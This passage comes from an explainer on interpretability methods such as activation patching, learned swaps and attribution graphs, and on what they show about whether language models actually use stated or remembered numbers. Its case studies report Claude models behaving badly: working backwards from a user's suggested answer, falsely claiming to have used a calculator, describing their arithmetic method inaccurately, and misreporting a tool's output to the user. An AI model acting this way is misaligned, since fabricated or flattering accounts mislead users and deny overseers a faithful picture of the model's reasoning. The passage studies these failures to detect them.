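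The researchers didn't know which activations to swap, so they trained a method called Boundless DAS to find them. This kind of training can find patterns that aren't meaningful. On an untrained network that couldn't do the task, it reached 69%, compared with 66% for always guessing the most common answer. The untrained network's match disappeared when they changed the instructions, but Alpaca's remained after a similar change. Activations found with the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked 95% of the time with $2.51 to $5.51.

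So the evidence that Alpaca checks the limits is fairly good. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a successful swap doesn't rule out another procedure that nobody thought to test.

Later work gives more reason to be careful with learned swaps. In the Alpaca study, swapping one check worked 90% of the time, although the model solved only 85% of ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a general explanation for why learning which part to copy can exaggerate an effect. Suppose that copying all the activations at some position changes them by Δ = (1, 0), and the output's sensitivity to each coordinate is w = (1, 1). The full copy has an effect of

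w · Δ = 1.

If we copy only the part of the change along a direction d of length 1, the effect is

(w · d)(Δ · d),

which reaches 1.207 when d points halfway between Δ and w. The part left out would have pushed the output back by 0.207. Training that rewards larger effects therefore tends to select directions like d. On a benchmark called CausalGym, the learned swaps typically scored two to three times as high as copying everything. Aiming the training at the effect of the full copy removed most of the excess.

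*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that a flexible enough search can match any network to any procedure, according to Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The Alpaca search was much more restricted, because it could only rotate the activations before choosing which to swap.

A model may not use a single procedure even for a simple sum. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the small model GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Through layer 4, swaps could change each number separately, so the network hadn't yet added them. By layer 11 it had only the total. In between, "add the first two, then the third" fitted best, but it worked for only some inputs. The researchers concluded that the network was in different states for different inputs, and they got better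 predictions by choosing a procedure according to the input. A model that switches between a stated and a remembered number presents the same difficulty, because an average over many questions can hide the fact that it uses two methods.

### Editing and patching the same step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text edits with patching by applying both to the same written steps. Their prompts list facts about made-up words, such as "The tov of Mip is Rell" and "The sarn of Rell is Dobu". (We chose these words but kept the paper's format.) The model has to find the sarn of the tov of Mip, so it writes Rell as its first step and answers Dobu. The paper's problems need two to six lookups. Since the words are invented, the model can't have learned the answers in training.

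For a text edit, the researchers replaced Rell with another word, such as Kesh, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The prompt also gives the sarn of Kesh, so they could predict the answer after the edit. For a patch, they first changed a fact in the prompt so that the model wrote Kesh itself. They then copied the activations at that word into the original run, where the text still contained Rell, and let the model continue. They used only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly in the required format. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, this was 224 of 250 runs.

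Text edits moved the answer to the predicted target in 88.2% of cases, and patching did so in 76.9%. The table shows how often the two tests agreed on the 851 steps that both covered. The paper reports the counts of 111 and 14, and the other two are calculated from its percentages.

| | Patch moved the answer to the target | Patch did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit moved the answer to the target | about 640 | 111 |
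| Text edit did not | 14 | about 86 |

The tests agreed on about 85% of the 851 steps. When a patch worked, the text edit almost always did too. Only the text edit worked on 111 steps and only the patch on 14, so the text edit's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher. The paper reports a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁵ that a split this uneven would occur by chance. That figure is too small because it treats the steps as independent, although many come from the same problem, but this dependence is very unlikely to explain the split.

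Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran several controls on the patches.

| What they patched in Qwen3-4B | Answer moved to the target |
|---|---|
| The written step, at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| The written step, at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| A random position, with the same activations | 9–12.5% |
| The original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| A position after the answer | 0% |

Patching the written step had a far larger effect than patching a random position, which served as the noise baseline. Another control showed that the model didn't simply repeat whatever the researchers inserted. When the activations came from a word in an unrelated problem, the model answered with that word only 1–15% of the time.

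The 83% is meant as a ceiling, because changing the original fact should change every later step. The paper says patching the written step reached about 96% of this ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is closer to 93%. By either figure, patching the written step produced most of the effect that patching could achieve.

Results were weaker for the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Patching at its best middle layer moved 54.8% of answers to the target, and text edits moved 67.6%. The share moved by patching fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six, while for Qwen3-4B it stayed between 75% and 79%. The smaller model had only 120 usable runs, so its figures for the longest problems are less certain.

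### What the gap means

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's answer depends on its written steps. They argue that the model may reread the edited text even if it hadn't needed the original step. They recommend treating the results of text edits as upper bounds on this dependence.

But patching has the same weakness, because it also gives the model a new value to use. So the researchers' argument explains why both rates might be too high, but it doesn't fully explain why the rate is higher for text edits.

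Another explanation is that patching at one layer misses some of the routes from the step to later words. When the model writes the next word, it can read the earlier step at every layer. A text edit changes the step at all of these layers, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the old word in place below that layer, where the model can still read it. Copying the whole step's activations from the edited text at every layer would make the model continue exactly as it does after the edit. In some of the 111 cases, the model may have used the step but read it below layer 8.

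The controls partly support this explanation. Patching the original fact reached only 83%, about 5 points below the rate for text edits, so perhaps half of the 11-point gap reflects a limit of these patches rather than a difference between the original fact and the written step. The patches were also at a disadvantage when the old and new words had different numbers of tokens, because the method then copied only part of the new word.

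The gap was largest on problems with two lookups (20.2 points) and fell to 6.6 points on problems with six. The paper takes this to mean that text edits mislead most on easy problems. But Qwen3-4B's patching rate hardly changed with the number of lookups, so the gap must have narrowed because text edits worked less often on longer problems. Longer problems give the model more chances to make a mistake after the edit, which could make text edits succeed less often without making them a more accurate measure of what the model used.

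A better way to separate the explanations would be to patch every layer, which reproduces the text edit, and then leave out one group of layers at a time. If leaving out the first few layers accounted for the gap between 88.2% and 76.9%, then the patch at layer 8 missed a route from the step to the answer. Until someone does this, 76.9% is a reasonable estimate of how often the step's content at layer 8 is enough to redirect the answer, and 88.2% is the same measure for the step as a whole.

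These results come from two small models in one family, and the experiments used invented words instead of numbers. A model can look up "Rell" again in the prompt, much as it can recalculate 3 × 4 after someone changes the baker's 12 to 15. But a model may process a number's digits separately, and nearby numbers can also be plausible answers. We don't know whether the gap would be larger or smaller for numbers.

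### Weaknesses of patching

An unchanged answer after a patch is hard to interpret if a backup component may have taken over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually enough to detect in the probabilities, even if the answer stays the same.

Patching in both directions also helps, because either direction alone can miss components that matter. Suppose that either of two attention heads can carry g to the end of the question. Disrupting one head doesn't change the answer, because the other still works. But if the tester starts with both disrupted and restores one, the correct answer returns. If the calculation instead needs both heads, disrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

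The choice of layer matters just as much. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that the position where patching has an effect moves from the changed word in early layers to the last token in later ones, as it did for the digits in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, patching the written step had no effect by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the model had already read it. Someone who tested only layer 20 would wrongly conclude that the model did not use the written step. Testing every layer and position avoids this mistake, but choosing the best result afterwards makes the effect look larger than it is. The tester should choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the effect on another.

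*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the measure of success can also change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two answers' logits, which are the scores the network converts into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can also raise the logit difference by making the old answer less likely. For a numerical question, the tester should therefore check that the new answer has become more likely.

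A more basic objection is that a patched network may be in a state that no real prompt would produce, and so might reach the predicted answer by a route it never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such states are common. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network in which one component responds to the input but doesn't affect the output, and another affects the output but doesn't respond to the input. Copying a mixture of the two changes the output as though the network normally used them together. Other researchers disputed how often this happens in practice.

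Liu and Chen tested the danger by adding hidden routes to four language models. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then trained a swap to change the pronoun in sentences about kings and queens. For the kinds of route that were easiest to detect, 81–100% of the swap's successes depended mainly on the added routes. Measuring how far the activations had moved from natural ones didn't reliably identify these false successes.

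In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusually active components. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of learned swap on a grammar task, after the researchers had blocked the most likely normal route. These figures could be too low, because the researchers' check can miss a route in which every component stays within its usual range. The tasks also involved grammar and pronouns, not arithmetic. Still, the largest problems arose with swaps that had been trained to succeed. Copying a number's complete activations from a closely matched prompt involves no such training, so this objection applies less to it.

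*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining interventions. Patching should restore the behaviour, disabling the same components should destroy it, and both effects should appear on new examples. Disabling four attention heads in DECOY met part of this standard, since random changes of the same size had almost no effect. For a stated number, the tester could also check for the exact target, patch in the opposite direction and try several unfamiliar values. A model that passes all of these tests is very likely to be using the number.

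All these methods require access to the network's activations, which the companies that run the largest commercial models rarely give to outsiders. Most testers can therefore only change the input to those models. The companies can also use internal methods such as attribution graphs, which map the features that led to an answer.

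## Case studies of production models

Anthropic has used attribution graphs to study several of its own Claude models. In some of these studies, a number from a user, a tool or the model's training conflicted with one that the model could work out, so the answer gave some evidence of which number the model had used. The graphs added evidence about the original run, which editing the prompt can't provide.

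### How an attribution graph is made

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers learn little from seeing that it is active. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. Few features are active at any one token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, the largest set had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. The researchers label a feature mainly by reading the passages in which it is most active.

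An attribution graph maps how the active features on one prompt led to one token of the answer. The contribution of one feature to a later one is

A = a × w,

where a is the first feature's activity and w is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. Suppose one feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5, and another has an activity of 3 and a connection of −0.2. They contribute 1 and −0.6, so the later feature receives 0.4. By following the largest contributions backwards from the answer, a researcher can trace it to particular words or digits in the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

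The features reproduce the MLP outputs with an error of about 22% for Haiku. The method adds the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The graph therefore always accounts for the model's output, but the real network may have computed that output differently. To check, researchers inhibit features in the real model, often by reversing the sign of their activity, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

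Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call them a biased sample.

### A suggested answer to a cosine problem

In one of these examples, a user asks Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423 and says that working it out by hand gave 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. In its working, it uses 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which gives about 3.78. Because 0.8 is fairly close, a reader could easily mistake it for a rough calculation that happened to support the user's answer.

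The graph showed Haiku working backwards from the suggested 4. Features for the 4 and the 5 fed into features for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", which made 8 a more likely next digit.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the suggestion. The table shows the cosine and final answer that three ways of working would produce for suggestions of 4, 3 and 2. (These values are illustrations, not the paper's results.)

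| What the model does | Suggestion of 4 | Suggestion of 3 | Suggestion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the cosine | 0.755, then 3.78 | 0.755, then 3.78 | 0.755, then 3.78 |
| Works backwards from the suggestion | 0.8, then 4 | 0.6, then 3 | 0.4, then 2 |
| Guesses 0.8, then repeats the suggestion | 0.8, then 4 | 0.8, then 3 | 0.8, then 2 |

Haiku's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested, which rules out the first row. A tester could distinguish between the other two rows by checking the cosine in each new piece of working, but not from the final answers alone. For the original suggestion of 4, the graph distinguishes between them.

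Making the same change to the suggestion never changed the result on a problem that Haiku could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. This is also 0.8, but here the graph showed Haiku finding the square root of 64. Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself on the way but still reached the same result, so it didn't simply follow every suggestion.

As a further check, the researchers inhibited features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. Inhibiting the features for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8" made a response beginning with 8 less likely.

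These methods have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Changing the suggestion produces a new run, so it is only indirect evidence about the original. The graph describes the original run, but it does so using an approximate copy of the network. Inhibition acts on the real network but, like patching, can put it in an unnatural state.

In a third example, the user asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. The researchers think it was guessing, but they can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. The guess could have been slightly informed, since the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

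None of this explains why Haiku used the suggestion. The graphs take the network's attention as given, so they can show that information moved from the user's 4 to a later token, but not why it moved. Lindsey and colleagues speculate that features related to flattery or to using hints might be responsible.

Later that year, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to cover attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. In one example, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, they found that Haiku attended to the option containing 1945 partly because features marking a correct answer were active there. For the cosine problem, the equivalent would be to find which features made the model attend to the user's 4.

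### The sum of 36 and 59

Claude's false account of its method, mentioned near the beginning, was about the sum 36 + 59. Haiku got 95 by combining two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using features that link a 6 and a 9 to an answer ending in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They made a second graph for this longer conversation and found the same features contributing to the 95.

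No changed-value test on the two numbers would have distinguished these methods, just as none would distinguish the different ways of calculating ½gt². The main evidence for separate routes comes from inhibition. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on what is carried from the last digits. But when Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for either number's last digit, the route that estimated the size stayed mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for the rough sizes likewise did not affect the last-digit route.

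The answers after inhibition are harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features inhibited, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, as if Haiku had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

In a more precise test, Haiku was completing a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicted 1995 as the year. The graph contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for adding a 6 and a 9. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. So Haiku seems to have combined the stated volume number with remembered information about the journal. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the year changed to 1998, which ends in the digit they expected.

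That result shows that Haiku used the last-digit features, but it doesn't distinguish separate routes from carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Replacing the features for 6 + 9 with those for 1 + 2 while Haiku adds 36 and 59 would be more informative. Carrying would then give 83, because 1 + 2 has no 1 to carry. Separate routes would give 93, the number closest to 92 that ends in 3.

### A tool result that the model changed

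Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a tendency to misreport tool results that are wrong or surprising. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer, unlike the models that copied a broken calculator's results, but it reported to the user that the tool had returned 491.

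The altered result shows that the model didn't copy the number from the tool and that its statement about the tool was false. But it doesn't show whether the 492 had any influence, or when the model worked out 491. Anthropic used an attribution graph and other internal methods to investigate those questions.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reported number come from the tool? | The altered result | No, because the tool returned 492 |
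| Did the 492 have any influence? | The graph | Yes, it made 492 a more likely answer |
| Where did the 491 come from? | The graph | The model had worked it out while reading the question, before calling the tool |
| Did the model register the mismatch? | Activations after the answer | Probably, once it had written 491 |

According to the graph, two routes favored different numbers. One led from the tool's result through a feature for "ends in 92". The other led from the earlier calculation through a feature for "ends in 91", and this route determined the number.

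Anthropic had made the graph because an initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, which suggested Opus 4.6 might have meant to mislead the user. Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on its earlier calculation and that the evidence didn't point to deliberate deception. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the graph is better evidence of where the 491 came from than of intent. A model that set out to misreport the result could have taken its number from the same calculation. To learn more about intent, researchers would have to find out why the model relied on its own answer when describing the tool's. The card doesn't explain this or describe inhibiting either route to confirm the graph.

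After the model wrote 491, features related to deception and mistakes became active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to describe activations in words. For the token after "491", one of its descriptions was "the assistant is attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". This is odd, since 491 was the right answer to the problem and wrong only as a report of the tool's result. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, its versions included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

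Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy afterwards and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading, or even deceptive. But activity that begins after the model has written a number can't have caused that number. This activity would fit a model that reported the wrong number by mistake and detected the mismatch only when it processed its own reply.

A tester without access to the model's internals could learn more by varying the tool's result and the correct answer separately. If she changed the tool's result to 497 and then to 941, she could see whether the model keeps reporting 491 however large the error is. If she changed the problem so that the correct answer became 503 while the tool still returned 492, and the model reported 503, that would confirm that the model calculated the number itself rather than remembering it.

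### Working out one answer and writing another

During the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw that the model's reasoning sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which it calls "answer thrashing". In the system card's example, the model has to find the area of a triangle, S. It reaches the equation −½S = −12 and correctly works out that S is 24, but keeps writing 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrects itself and then writes 48 again. Its final reply derives 24 but gives the area as 48 cm².

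The card says that this often happened on problems that had a wrong answer in the training data. In this case, training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The activation oracle's description of one token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48". Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

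The wrong label had the same effect as a well-chosen value in a changed-value test. If the label had been correct, the model could have written a page of valid working and then given 24 from memory, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect it. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can write correct working and then give an answer that came from somewhere else.

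The card reports no test with changed numbers. If a tester altered the triangle to give it an area of 30 cm², an answer of 48 would be strong evidence that the model had memorised 48 for this kind of problem. An answer of 30 would be less informative, because the altered problem might be too different from the memorised one to trigger the old answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model offered only to selected partners, revises the explanation. Anthropic saw thrashing in varied situations, including on variable names in code, where there was no wrongly labelled answer to memorise. It now suggests that memorised sequences more broadly, not just memorised answers, can cause thrashing. This makes the triangle a special case, but doesn't contradict the account of where its 48 came from.

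Anthropic reports thrashing in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of around 0.03% for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovered and answered correctly, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic didn't see this kind of distressed reasoning when it piloted Opus 4.6 in ordinary use, and it doesn't expect thrashing to be common in either model outside training.

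### From single cases to rates

The thrashing estimate counts only visible struggles, so it doesn't measure how often models give remembered answers. For the cosine problem, Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often Haiku works backwards from a suggestion across different problems. For the 492, the Opus 4.6 card doesn't report how often the model misstates a tool's result.

A tester could estimate such a rate by choosing problems at random and reporting every result. If a model worked backwards from the suggestion in all n problems, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be

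0.05^(1/n).

This is about 86% for 20 problems but only 5% for a single problem, and even then only if the problem was chosen at random. Anthropic published the cosine problem because the analysis had worked, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

Lindsey and colleagues' expectations may also have influenced their analysis. They had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problem, and they acknowledge that hidden reasoning would be harder to detect without one. However, they labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of inhibition, which limited their freedom to fit the explanation to the results. They still think their method would very likely miss important computations in other cases, so a graph with no sign of a suggested number is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

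Anthropic developed both the models and the methods, and carried out these analyses itself. Outsiders can vary the suggested answer or the tool's result, but they can't check the graphs without access to the models' activations. Ameisen and colleagues have published guidance and code for building graphs, which other researchers can apply to open models. However, finding a similar computation in another model wouldn't confirm what happened inside Haiku or Opus 4.6.
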